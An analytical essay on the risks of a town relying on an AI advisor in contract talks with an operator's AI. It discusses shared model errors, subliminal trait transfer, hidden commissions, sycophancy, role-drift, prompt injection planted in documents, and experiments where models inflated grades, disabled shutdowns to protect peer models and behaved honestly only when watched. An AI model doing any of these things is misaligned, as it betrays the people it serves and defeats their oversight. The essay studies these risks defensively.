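Developers train their models on overlapping text, so a common misconception about water indices could end up in all of them. Later training can make the models more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. It used saved copies of open models from different stages of training and traced most of the convergence to training on examples of good answers.

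Other models often write the examples a model is trained on. Kuai and colleagues cite evidence that a student model keeps recognisable traces of the teacher whose output it learned from, even when the student's developer had no access to the teacher's internals. Two advisors could therefore have the same teacher even if their developers never worked together.

Many products also share a base model, the general model that a company adapts for a particular use. Twenty firms could sell contract advisors to towns under 20 names but use only two or three base models, because few companies can afford to build one. A buyer may not be able to tell from the names which products share a model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the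 two.

A shared base can also make it easier for traits to pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and others called this subliminal learning in 2025. In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats, and the student sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and others proposed that when two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's output makes it more like the other in general.

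Researchers still disagree about how much the common base matters. Cloud and others found no transfer between different base models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen for three animals. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different bases, using small models whose training histories they could compare. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35 points for a shared base. A common base therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but transfer was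 much stronger with one.

Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy that was good at it. A Nemotron model trained the same way on a teacher's answers scored 9.5%, versus 9.3% for its control.

None of these experiments passed on a blind spot about contracts, and a liking for cats is very different from a tendency to misread a pump clause. But the experiments show that an advisor's maker can't rule out inherited traits by removing suspicious examples from the training data. If the town's advisor was trained on output from the model behind the operator's AI, and both were built on the same base model, the advisor might have picked up habits that nobody would find by inspecting the data.

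### What a different advisor buys, and what it costs

Choosing an advisor from a different developer than the counterparty's seems to help only a little. On an easier mix of questions, Chen measured error correlations of 0.53 within a developer's family of models and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a second checker from a different family shared no fewer errors with the first than one from the same family did. Adding a second checker helped most when one model was reluctant to give a verdict and the other was decisive.

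Errors were much more independent when the models differed in capability. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Their averages give a rough estimate of how much a second advisor would help if the first is a leading model that is right 89% of the time. Another leading model from a different provider would correct about 52% of the first one's mistakes, while a small model that is right only 66% of the time would correct about 57%.

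But more independence helps only if someone can sort the good objections from the bad. The small model would also dispute about a third of the first advisor's correct answers, compared with about 6% for the second leading model. If the same rates held for a contract with 300 clauses, the council's part-time lawyer would have to deal with almost 90 mistaken objections from the small model, or about 17 from the second leading model.

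Majority votes show the same tradeoff. The table's accuracy and correlation figures are for RewardBench, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a second set of comparisons.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Majority vote, RewardBench | Majority vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
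| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The mixed group did slightly worse than the three leading models on the first test (by seven questions out of 400) and slightly better on the second (by ten out of 300). Kim and colleagues got a similar result when they simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the single best one, although when the models were equally good, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model.

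The town council could have every objection checked against the text, whichever advisor raised it, instead of letting its advisors vote. In a vote, one advisor that spots the trap loses to two that miss it. If every objection is checked, a weaker but different advisor can add protection without overruling the stronger one, as long as the number of objections stays manageable.

Even a varied group of models may give the council little independent advice on whether to sign at all. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) gave 16 models 15 cases with no single correct answer. Measured by variety, their answers amounted to fewer than two independent contributions, compared with 1.43 from running one model repeatedly.

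For some clauses, the town would do better with a different kind of system. A short program that recomputes the index from public rainfall records doesn't rely on the assumption that a high value means neglected pumps, and it would show the index rising in every dry year. But it couldn't read the rest of the contract, and someone would have to know that the index was worth checking. A hydrologist would know, and people's errors seem to be less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

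Using advisors of different origins may also make collusion harder, and comparing several advisors can help expose a disloyal one, but the advisors may still make the same honest mistakes.

### Testing for shared errors before hiring

To learn how similar two advisors are, a council needs to test both on the same contract clauses, with traps that are already known from past disputes or that a lawyer planted. The council then counts how many of the first advisor's misses the second one catches, which it can't learn from their brand names or separate scores. It should also count false alarms, or it might hire an advisor that objects to everything.

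The test has to be fairly large. If each advisor misses 20% of the traps, a set of 100 gives the council only 20 misses by the first advisor to examine. If the second advisor also misses 12 of those 20, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Narrowing this to within ten percentage points would take around 500 traps, which is too much work for one town but reasonable for a laboratory that tests advisors for many towns.

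Shared failures on easy clauses deserve the most attention, because difficulty can't explain them. When Kuai and colleagues gave more weight to easy questions, the correlation between their measure and how much a judge overrated a model rose from 0.29 to 0.51. Using the measure to weight the judges' votes raised accuracy from 84.7% under a simple majority vote to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by their accuracy alone reached 88.1%. A council with a small budget should probably test its advisors for skill before it tests them for shared failures.

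A measure based on data compression may be an easier way to narrow the list of candidates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used one to compare 38 models and found that shared failure beyond chance was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar ones. A measure of how far the models' answers differed in meaning predicted almost none of this shared failure. Two advisors that give quite different answers may therefore still fail on the same clauses.

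Ideally, the operator's AI would take the same test, because the town most needs to know whether its advisor makes the same mistakes as that system. The council could make this a condition of bidding. If the operator refuses, the council can compare its candidates' mistakes with those of the most widely used models, and choose an advisor only after the operator has submitted a final draft. An operator that doesn't know which advisor it will face can't tailor a clause to that one alone, although a clause written to get past one model will also get past the others if they have the same blind spots. The laboratory would also have to repeat the test whenever a developer updates its model, because an update can change which clauses the advisor misses.

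## Advisors that serve someone else

A laboratory can measure how many traps an advisor misses and how closely its mistakes match those of the operator's AI, but these measurements don't show whom the advisor works for or whether its maker earns a commission when the town signs. The council should check both before the talks begin, while it can still hire a different advisor.

Commissions are only one way an advisor can end up serving someone other than its principal. The company that built the operator's AI may also have supplied the advisor. The advisor may have learned to please its users instead of serving them. Or its training may have given it a goal that nobody chose, in which case an auditor looking for payments would find none.

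### Who pays the advisor's maker

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it at the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets the right item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. By the usual standards for AI systems, the agent was helpful and caused no apparent harm.

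A company can arrange this with a few lines in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Models generally put these instructions ahead of the user's requests. Riedl and Desai cite OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, which ranked the user's instructions below those of the platform and the developer. That order makes sense for a shop's own assistant, and in one of OpenAI's examples such an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product. It becomes a problem when a company sells buyers an agent that is supposed to represent them and runs it the same way. One hidden line telling the town's advisor to treat transfers of equipment as routine could be enough to get the pump clause past the council.

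The maker's interest could also be less direct than a commission. For example, it might sell computing power to the operator, or hope to. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, imagines an assistant that gives advice on small-business loans on a platform funded by payday lenders. These cases are hypothetical, but Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, cites a report that Snapchat used people's conversations with its chatbot to target advertising at them. That report is about using customers' information, not slanting advice, but it would worry a town whose advisor knows the worst terms the town would accept.

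Paying for the advisor removes some of these conflicts, unless its maker also takes money from operators. Boine adds that payment helps only when the person who pays is also the person the system affects. In the town's case, the council would pay for the advisor, but the contract would affect every resident.

### How a small bias makes advice vague

If the council cannot check what a slightly biased advisor says, it cannot make that advisor almost as useful as a loyal one just by allowing for the bias. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in 1982.

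Suppose the council must also decide how much of the town's old pipe network to replace, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The advisor knows the right amount, but the council doesn't and thinks every amount is equally likely to be right. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and what that side wants. The council wants the right amount. The only disagreement is that the advisor always wants b = 1/20 (five percentage points) more than that, because its maker earns a little on every pipe.

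If the council believed exact figures, the advisor would report 45% whenever the right amount was 40%. The council knows this, so it would subtract five points, and the advisor would then add ten. The council therefore can't trust any exact figure, but it can trust a rough statement, because exaggerating by a whole category would often lead it to replace more than even the advisor wants.

When the council hears a category, its best response is the middle of that range. Take two neighbouring categories, one running from s to t and the other from t to u. If the right amount is exactly t, the advisor must have no reason to prefer either category, so the amount it wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between the council's two responses:

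t + b = ½ × [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2].

This simplifies to u − t = (t − s) + 4b, so each category is wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2. With three categories, the widths are w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, where w is the width of the lowest. They must add up to 1, so w is about 0.13. A fourth category will not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

| Right amount to replace | What the advisor reports | What the council replaces |
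|---|---|---|
| Under 13% | "A little" | 7% |
| 13% to 47% | "Some" | 30% |
| Over 47% | "A lot" | 73% |

This is the most informative outcome possible in the model. The advisor never makes a false statement, but the council's typical error is about 13 points, more than twice the bias that caused it. If the council could be sure that the bias was no more than five points, it would do better to let the advisor choose the amount and accept a result that is five points too high every time. If b is 1/4 or more, only one category is possible, so the council learns nothing and would replace half the network whatever the advisor said.

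The advice is most precise when the advisor recommends a low amount, against its maker's interest. A council can therefore learn more from an advisor on commission if the advisor recommends buying little than if it recommends buying a lot.

The model leaves out evidence. If the advisor has to show which pipes leak, and the council can send somebody to look, the advisor can no longer distort the answer. A conflict of interest therefore does the most damage to judgments that a council can't verify, such as whether the contract as a whole is worth signing. The result can matter even if a language model doesn't reason strategically, because the company that writes its instructions can, and training that rewards sales might push the language model towards the same vagueness.

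### What disclosure does

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Erickson suggests that an assistant could disclose a conflict at the top of a message, and refuse to advise if the conflict is bad enough. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure among people can backfire. In their experiment, participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisors who earned more when the estimates were too high. Even participants who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough, and disclosure could make the advice itself more biased.

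Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra bias. Advisors may feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, and they may exaggerate on purpose because they expect the other person to discount their advice. In his doctoral dissertation of the same title, Cain compares disclosure to telling an audience to "cover its ears" and encouraging advisors to "yell even louder."

Crawford and Sobel's council knows the exact size of the bias and corrects for it perfectly. Real people have to guess how strongly the money tempted the advisor. Cain reports research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might sway doctors in general, but few could imagine it of their own doctor. People also struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one study he describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year Attila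 the Hun was defeated in Europe, and those with higher numbers tended to guess later years.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews later experiments, which gave mixed results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisors could build a reputation and the people they advised learned the true values afterwards. Church and Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that advisors in both experiments knew a range that contained the true value, so anything outside it was plainly a lie. A real doctor or broker can usually say, and often believe, that the advice was reasonable. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but Church and Kuang also acknowledged that sanctions would be less effective where nobody can tell bias from bad luck. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*,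 also used coin jars and let advisors build reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

All these advisors were people, and some of the effects may be weaker with AI. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people followed advice they distrusted because rejecting it seemed insulting. The pressure eased when they could decline in private, and a council is unlikely to worry about offending software. A model may also have no scruples that a disclosure could weaken, although the staff who write its instructions do. Deliberate exaggeration is a more serious concern. If a disclosure reduced sales and the maker kept training the model to restore them, the model could learn to sell harder without anyone deciding that it should.

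One advantage of AI advisors is that a laboratory can put the same question to two copies of an advisor, one with the seller's instruction and one without, and measure the difference between their answers. This would bring the town closer to the conditions in Koch and Schmidt's study, where bad advice was easy to identify and disclosure helped.

Without such a test, the council should treat a disclosed commission as a reason to look for another advisor. Discounting the advice a little isn't enough. If the council has to keep the advisor, it could get unbiased advice as well and compare the two. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice.

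### When the other side supplies the advisor

The operator might offer the council a free AI advisor that already knows the contract. Or the council might choose its own assistant and then find that the same company built the AI that drafted the contract. A close legal parallel arises when a bank lends to a husband's business and takes the family home as security. His wife then needs advice from a solicitor, who often works for her husband too.

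The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with several such cases together in Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) in 2001. Banks preferred to get a solicitor's written confirmation that he had explained the documents to the wife, rather than explain the risks to her directly. Lawyers for the wives argued that the advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew it, and that the system was a charade. The Law Society's *Undue influence*, a guide for solicitors, notes that many negligence claims arose because solicitors saw the task as little more than a formality.

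The court set out a minimum that the advice should normally cover. Most of it translates easily to the water contract.

| What the solicitor should do | What the town's advisor could do |
|---|---|
| Explain the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home | Explain that the town could lose control of its pumps, and how it would get them back |
| Explain how serious the risk is, including that the bank might change the terms without asking her | Work out how often the index would have passed the threshold, and whether the operator may revise it |
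| Make clear that the choice is hers | Set out what the town can do if it does not sign |
| Ask whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer him to negotiate | Get the council's permission before confirming anything to the operator |
| Refuse to give the confirmation if the bank withholds information he needs | Refuse to certify the clause if the operator withholds the formula |

The solicitor should also see the wife in person, without her husband, and avoid technical language. If he thinks the deal is bad for her, he should say so and give his reasons, but he cannot stop her from signing. He should withdraw only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

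The court found it harder to decide whether the wife's solicitor could also act for her husband or the bank. A wife may speak less freely to her husband's solicitor, who may put her interests second without realising it. But a separate solicitor costs more, and a family solicitor may know her circumstances better. The court decided that one solicitor may act for both if he is satisfied that this is in her best interests and creates no conflict. He must stop acting for her if he sees a real risk that his other duties will inhibit his advice to her.

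The court's reasons mostly count against letting the operator's AI company supply the town's advisor, though its decision may seem to permit this. The court relied on the solicitor's legal and professional duties, which he owes to the wife alone while he advises her, and on the bank having no control over what he tells her. A company that builds both AI systems controls both, and no professional body can bar its model from practising. The argument from cost is also weaker, because hiring a second AI advisor should cost far less than hiring a second solicitor.

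Etridge also shows who bears the loss when the advice is bad. The court refused to treat the solicitor as the bank's agent. A wife whose solicitor failed her could sue him, but the bank could ordinarily rely on his confirmation unless it knew, or should have realised, that she had not received proper advice. Although the ruling concerns guarantees rather than municipal contracts, a council should be careful about letting its advisor certify to the operator that the town has understood the deal. Charles Helm gave Rhodes's agents a similar certificate in 1888.

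### Flattery

An advisor can fail its principal without being paid by the other side. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. As a result, models tend to affirm whatever the user thinks, which is known as sycophancy. Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that sycophancy arises wherever developers use this kind of training, whatever their business model. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic.

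According to Lange, whether this is disloyal depends on what the developer is trying to increase. A developer that trains its model on signals of real benefit to users has no conflict of interest. Relying on user satisfaction, an imperfect substitute for benefit, is at first a failure of competence. It becomes a failure of loyalty if the developer knows that satisfied users are getting bad advice and doesn't fix the problem because people would then use the product less. A developer that trains for retention or revenue has a conflict from the start.

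Suppose the mayor who wants the contract signed before the election is also the person who talks to the advisor and rates its answers. An advisor that has learned to please its user will serve the mayor at the town's expense. Lange's account deals with individual users and doesn't address what a developer owes when several users want different things. The council could protect itself a little if a councillor who opposes the contract questioned the advisor separately. If the advisor tells the mayor and the councillor what each hoped to hear, the council will at least learn that it adjusts its advice to please whoever is asking.

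Lange argues that the system has to be candid in the conversation itself, because people forget earlier warnings or assume that the present conversation is an exception. A warning when the council first logs in would therefore not help much.

Making an advisor less agreeable also carries a risk. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber compares a good advisor to a doctor, who serves the patient's health and not strictly the patient's preferences. But Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant resist users more often because it has decided this is good for them. Although the developer announces the change in advance and expects to lose business, Lange still counts it as a breach of good faith, because the users never authorised the developer to decide what was good for them. The judges in Etridge took a similar view of a wife who wanted to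 make a financially unwise deal for her own reasons.

A loyal advisor should therefore tell the council plainly that the tariff is too high. If the council wants the contract anyway, perhaps because the operator has promised to keep 200 jobs in the town, the advisor should help it get the best version of that deal.

### Goals that nobody chose

An AI system can also pursue a goal that neither its maker nor its user wanted. Boine gives the example of engineers who, in 1998, trained a program to land an aircraft and measured its success by its score in a flight simulator. The program reached the target score every time by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics, without learning to land the aircraft.

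A contract advisor could go wrong in the same way. If its developer trains it on past negotiations and rewards it when the parties sign, because the developer assumes that a signed contract means a satisfied client, the advisor may learn that clients are more likely to sign after a short list of objections and start leaving objections out. The town would be no better off than if the operator had paid for the omissions, but an investigation of the company's accounts would find no such payment.

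Sometimes a developer deliberately chooses a value but doesn't foresee how it will disadvantage the user. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. Its training made it care about animal cruelty, so it passes over the cheapest seller for one that has promised to help end such cruelty. Many buyers might approve, but this buyer didn't ask for that and pays more without knowing why.

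It is hard to say how common such goals are. According to *Governing AI Agents*, the evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own is limited but growing, and much of the harm they do comes from incompetence. An advisor with a hidden objective and one that misread the formula look alike to the council, since both fail to report the pump clause. Telling them apart requires testing the model or examining its internals, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

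### The duty of loyalty

When people act for others, the law imposes a duty of loyalty on them. *Governing AI Agents* lists four things that this duty forbids an agent to do under American law:

- take a material benefit from a deal made on the principal's behalf
- support the opposing party in that deal
- compete with the principal or help its competitors
- use the principal's property or confidential information for itself or a third party

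An agent can break these rules even if the principal is happy with the outcome. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a buyer sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the buyer for the full $10,000 and keep the difference. Because the duty is so broad, the principal also doesn't have to list every trick in advance.

Erickson says that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of someone entrusted with another's interests. An AI system cannot owe this duty itself, because the law requires an agent to be a person or organisation with legal capacity and to agree to act.

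Lange argues that the developer should owe the duty instead. A relationship can become fiduciary when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on that. In his view, a developer undertakes this when it designs an assistant to seem attentive to the user's interests and invites the user to depend on it, and small print to the contrary may not cancel the undertaking. His argument is strongest for assistants that people consult for months about sensitive matters, and it may not cover a model that the town downloads and runs itself.

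If Lange is right, the conflict is a breach whether or not it hurts anyone, just as a trustee who puts trust money into her own venture is in breach even if the venture succeeds. The developer would have to end the conflict if it could. Otherwise it would have to keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for example by separating the staff who set revenue targets from those who train the model. If that failed, it would have to stop the activity. This is a philosopher's proposal, not settled law. Lange acknowledges that critics of similar proposals for online platforms feared the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation.

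One objection is that a legal duty binds the company but has no effect on the model. Human agents stay loyal partly because they want to be paid and do not want to be sued. *Governing AI Agents* points out that these incentives do not obviously influence an AI system, and that designing one to care about money would create the conflict of interest that the law is trying to prevent. A council with a disloyal advisor might therefore have a strong case against the company and still be bound by a bad contract.

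Erickson replies that the company is the right party to bind, since it designs and deploys the system. Lange adds that correcting the model's answers would not remove the company's conflict of interest, because it would still profit from slanted advice and face the same temptation when it next updated the model. The company should therefore be bound by a duty even if tests find no slant in its current model.

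This reply is convincing for commissions and secret instructions, which a company adds and can remove. It works fairly well for flattery, which a company can measure and reduce. It is much weaker for a goal that nobody chose, because even an honest company can't remove a goal it doesn't know about. Lange's separate duty of care helps a little here, since it requires developers to look for harm and doesn't excuse those who could have found it but didn't. But *Governing AI Agents* concedes that applying the duty of loyalty to an AI system's behaviour is, on some level, the same problem as getting AI systems to do what people want. Making a company legally responsible for solving that problem doesn't give it a way to do so.

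The town can write a duty of loyalty into its contract with the advisor's maker without waiting for courts to accept any of this. The maker would promise to take no money from any bidder, to show the council every standing instruction the advisor receives, and to use the town's figures only to advise the town. It would have to hand over any profit it made by breaking these terms. The council could also include a presumption of disloyalty, an idea from *Governing AI Agents*, which would require the maker to show in a dispute that the advice served the town. But the council can enforce these terms only if it suspects a breach, and it may have no reason to, just as the shopper who paid $450 had no reason to look for the $425 offer.

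## Advisors won over by the counterparty

An advisor can pass every check before the talks begin and still end up helping the operator. During the talks, it may exchange hundreds of messages with the operator's AI between two council meetings, and most of what it reads will come from the other side.

The operator's AI might persuade the advisor without good evidence. The advisor might lose track of its role in a long conversation and begin to speak for the operator, or obey an instruction that somebody planted in a document. It might also collude with the operator's AI, which means deliberately cooperating with it at the town's expense. In the other cases, the advisor may still be trying to serve the town.

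### Persuasion without good reasons

A loyal advisor should sometimes change its mind. If it objects to the pump clause because the index rises in dry years, and the operator's AI shows that the formula already corrects for rainfall, the advisor should drop the objection. The danger is that an invented credential or a well-written paragraph will also persuade it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers looked for contractors or Mexican restaurants, and agents acting for the businesses answered questions and made offers. A customer might want a particular dish and live music, and a restaurant that lacked either was worth nothing to that customer. The researchers then gave some businesses descriptions containing fake awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors.

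GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly ignored these claims. The dishonest business typically received less than one payment out of a possible three from them, and no tactic had much effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did worse. The two small models were especially susceptible to fake awards and claims of popularity. GPT-OSS-20B is newer than GPT-4.1, so a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant. A council that chooses a small model because it can run on the town's own computers should first test it for this weakness.

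Like every other model in the study, Sonnet 4.5 also strongly favoured the first offer it received, a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. Across the models, first offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers often had almost no chance. In some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, without waiting for a better one. Even in the least biased result, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to respond 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that responding first gave an advantage of 10 to 30 times, larger than that of any other competitive factor they measured.

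When the number of search results the agents received rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

A council can deal with part of this by setting a deadline for bids and showing them all to the advisor at once, as in a sealed tender. But once the town is negotiating with a single operator, the operator's draft of each clause again serves as the first offer. The council could have the advisor write its own version of the pump clause before reading the operator's.

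### A preference for AI-written text

The advisor may also prefer the operator's text because an AI wrote it. Laurito and others tested this in a 2025 PNAS paper, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes and reanalyses their experiment. The experiment used 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five language models. The same five models chose between the human's description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the product description, the models chose it over the human's 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

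An early version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), warned that AI agents making economic decisions could end up discriminating against people in general. The town's municipal engineer might be one of them. If she had written a 12-page plan for keeping the pumps in public hands, an advisor comparing it with the operator's polished proposal might favour the proposal for reasons unrelated to the water supply.

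Using an advisor and an operator's AI from different developers would do little to make the advisor fairer to the engineer, judging by a test of models that are now old. Żatuchin, who also works for a company called Rankfor.AI, tested whether models had an extra preference for their own writing, beyond their general preference for text by AI. He found no clear sign of one: the estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 4.6 points.

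Having one model rewrite both proposals in the same style might do more. Żatuchin cites a study in which this reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half, though that is a different bias. The order of the two texts also mattered, and in the typical run that recorded it, order alone decided the choice for 40% of the items. The advisor should therefore compare any two proposals in both orders and tell the council if its answer changes.

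### Losing the role

An advisor can start acting for the counterparty without being persuaded of anything. In *Echoing*, a Salesforce study, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents book hotel rooms, sell cars and arrange supply contracts. Each agent had private instructions and its own private measure of success. In some conversations, an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner, which the researchers call echoing. In one, the customer's agent began speaking as if it worked for the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. A human customer would probably have noticed the change of role at once.

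The study covered more than 2,500 conversations and 22 set-ups of the customer's model. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether an agent had echoed. Its verdicts matched people's in 91.1% of a sample of 150. Rates of echoing varied widely between models.

| Model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10%, depending on the type of deal |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% |
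| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4o | 17% in supply contracts, 25% in hotels, 58% in car sales |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64% to 73% |

GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, did best, but the much older Llama model also did well, so newer models were not always better. Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for the others, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not lower the rate.

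Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, which is a concern for the town because its advisor acts for a buyer. Shekkizhar and Cosentino suggest this may be because training data contains more examples of models acting for businesses. Echoing was much less common in simulated medical consultations, perhaps because the roles of doctor and patient are so clearly different.

Echoing began after about eight turns on average, and became more likely as a conversation went on. Agents in the study usually finished in fewer than ten turns each, whereas a 400-page contract could take hundreds, and nobody knows whether the risk would keep rising for that long. The council would not detect echoing from the fact that a deal was completed, because 93% of all the conversations ended in one. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that an echoing agent gets its principal worse terms, but they measured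 how often agents slipped out of their role, not how much money was lost.

Firmly telling the agent whom it represents did not work well. Some models improved when instructed that they represented only the customer's interests and were not responsible for the hotel's revenue, but Gemini-2.5-Flash still echoed in well over half its conversations. Changing the message format worked better. When the researchers made GPT and Claude Sonnet agents state their role in a separate field with every message, echoing fell to about 9%. The town could easily require this of its advisor.

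The council could also split the talks into short sessions and start each with a fresh copy of the advisor, given the council's instructions and a list of what the parties had agreed. This is untested, and when Shekkizhar and colleagues reminded agents of their roles during a conversation, the conversation became disordered. The council should at least not let the operator's AI write the list.

### Instructions in the documents

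A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the documents it must read as text, and it can't always tell which text to obey. If the operator's draft contains instructions addressed to the advisor, the advisor may follow them. Researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike an argument, these instructions don't have to include any reason to comply, so good judgment about water contracts doesn't protect the advisor against them.

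The tactics Bansal and colleagues tested in their market included a weaker and a stronger planted instruction. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the business that had planted one. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 resisted them. Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly did too, but the stronger version partly swayed it in the restaurant market, where the business that planted it received a mean of 1.6 payments out of three.

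The best models of late 2025 were therefore hard to hijack with a fixed set of simple attacks placed in short descriptions. A 400-page contract has much more room for a planted passage, and the operator could test the passage in advance, as it could the pump clause. An advisor should at least do well on a fixed test, but doing well does not prove that it is safe.

Planting an instruction would also be risky for the operator, because it stays in a document that the operator delivered and the town's lawyer could show it to a judge, whereas a misleading argument in a conversation is easy to deny. This risk is a deterrent only if somebody finds the passage, and people rarely read the parts of a contract that they have hired an AI to read for them.

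The council can limit the damage by dividing the work between two copies of the advisor. The copy that reads the operator's documents should have no power to commit the town and no access to the worst terms the town would accept. It can pass its findings to the second copy on a fixed form, with fields for clause numbers, dates and amounts. Free text would be more informative, but could carry the planted instruction too.

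### Collusion

An advisor and a counterparty will collude only if each has something to gain or is at least inclined to help the other. It isn't obvious what an advisor could want from the operator's AI, but recent experiments suggest that models sometimes help each other against instructions even when offered nothing.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes experiments in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, tasks such as grading another model's work. If a model did its task honestly, the other model would be shut down. The researchers didn't tell the models to prevent this, but all seven sometimes tried. Some inflated the other model's marks or disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some behaved honestly only when they thought people were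 watching. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task, which would be much less dangerous in an advisor.

The models also protected partners that had been uncooperative, though less often. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that her team does not know why the models do this. They may be acting out a role learned from stories, or overapplying a rule against causing harm. These were recent models, so the improvement in resistance to fake reviews and planted instructions does not extend to this behaviour.

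An important difference from the scenarios is that a hard bargain over water does not normally put the operator's AI at risk of deletion. The negotiation would be closer to the scenarios if the advisor found a serious error in the operator's model of the pumps and expected the operator to replace its AI once the council complained. The experiments give some reason to worry that the advisor would then understate the error.

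Agents can also organise on a large scale without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to plan an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents all belonged to one developer and did not represent opposing parties, so the incident is only indirect evidence about an advisor and a counterparty.

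### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than any human. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he objects to the assumption that advanced AI systems would naturally act as a single bloc. He says that whether they collude depends on conditions their designers control.

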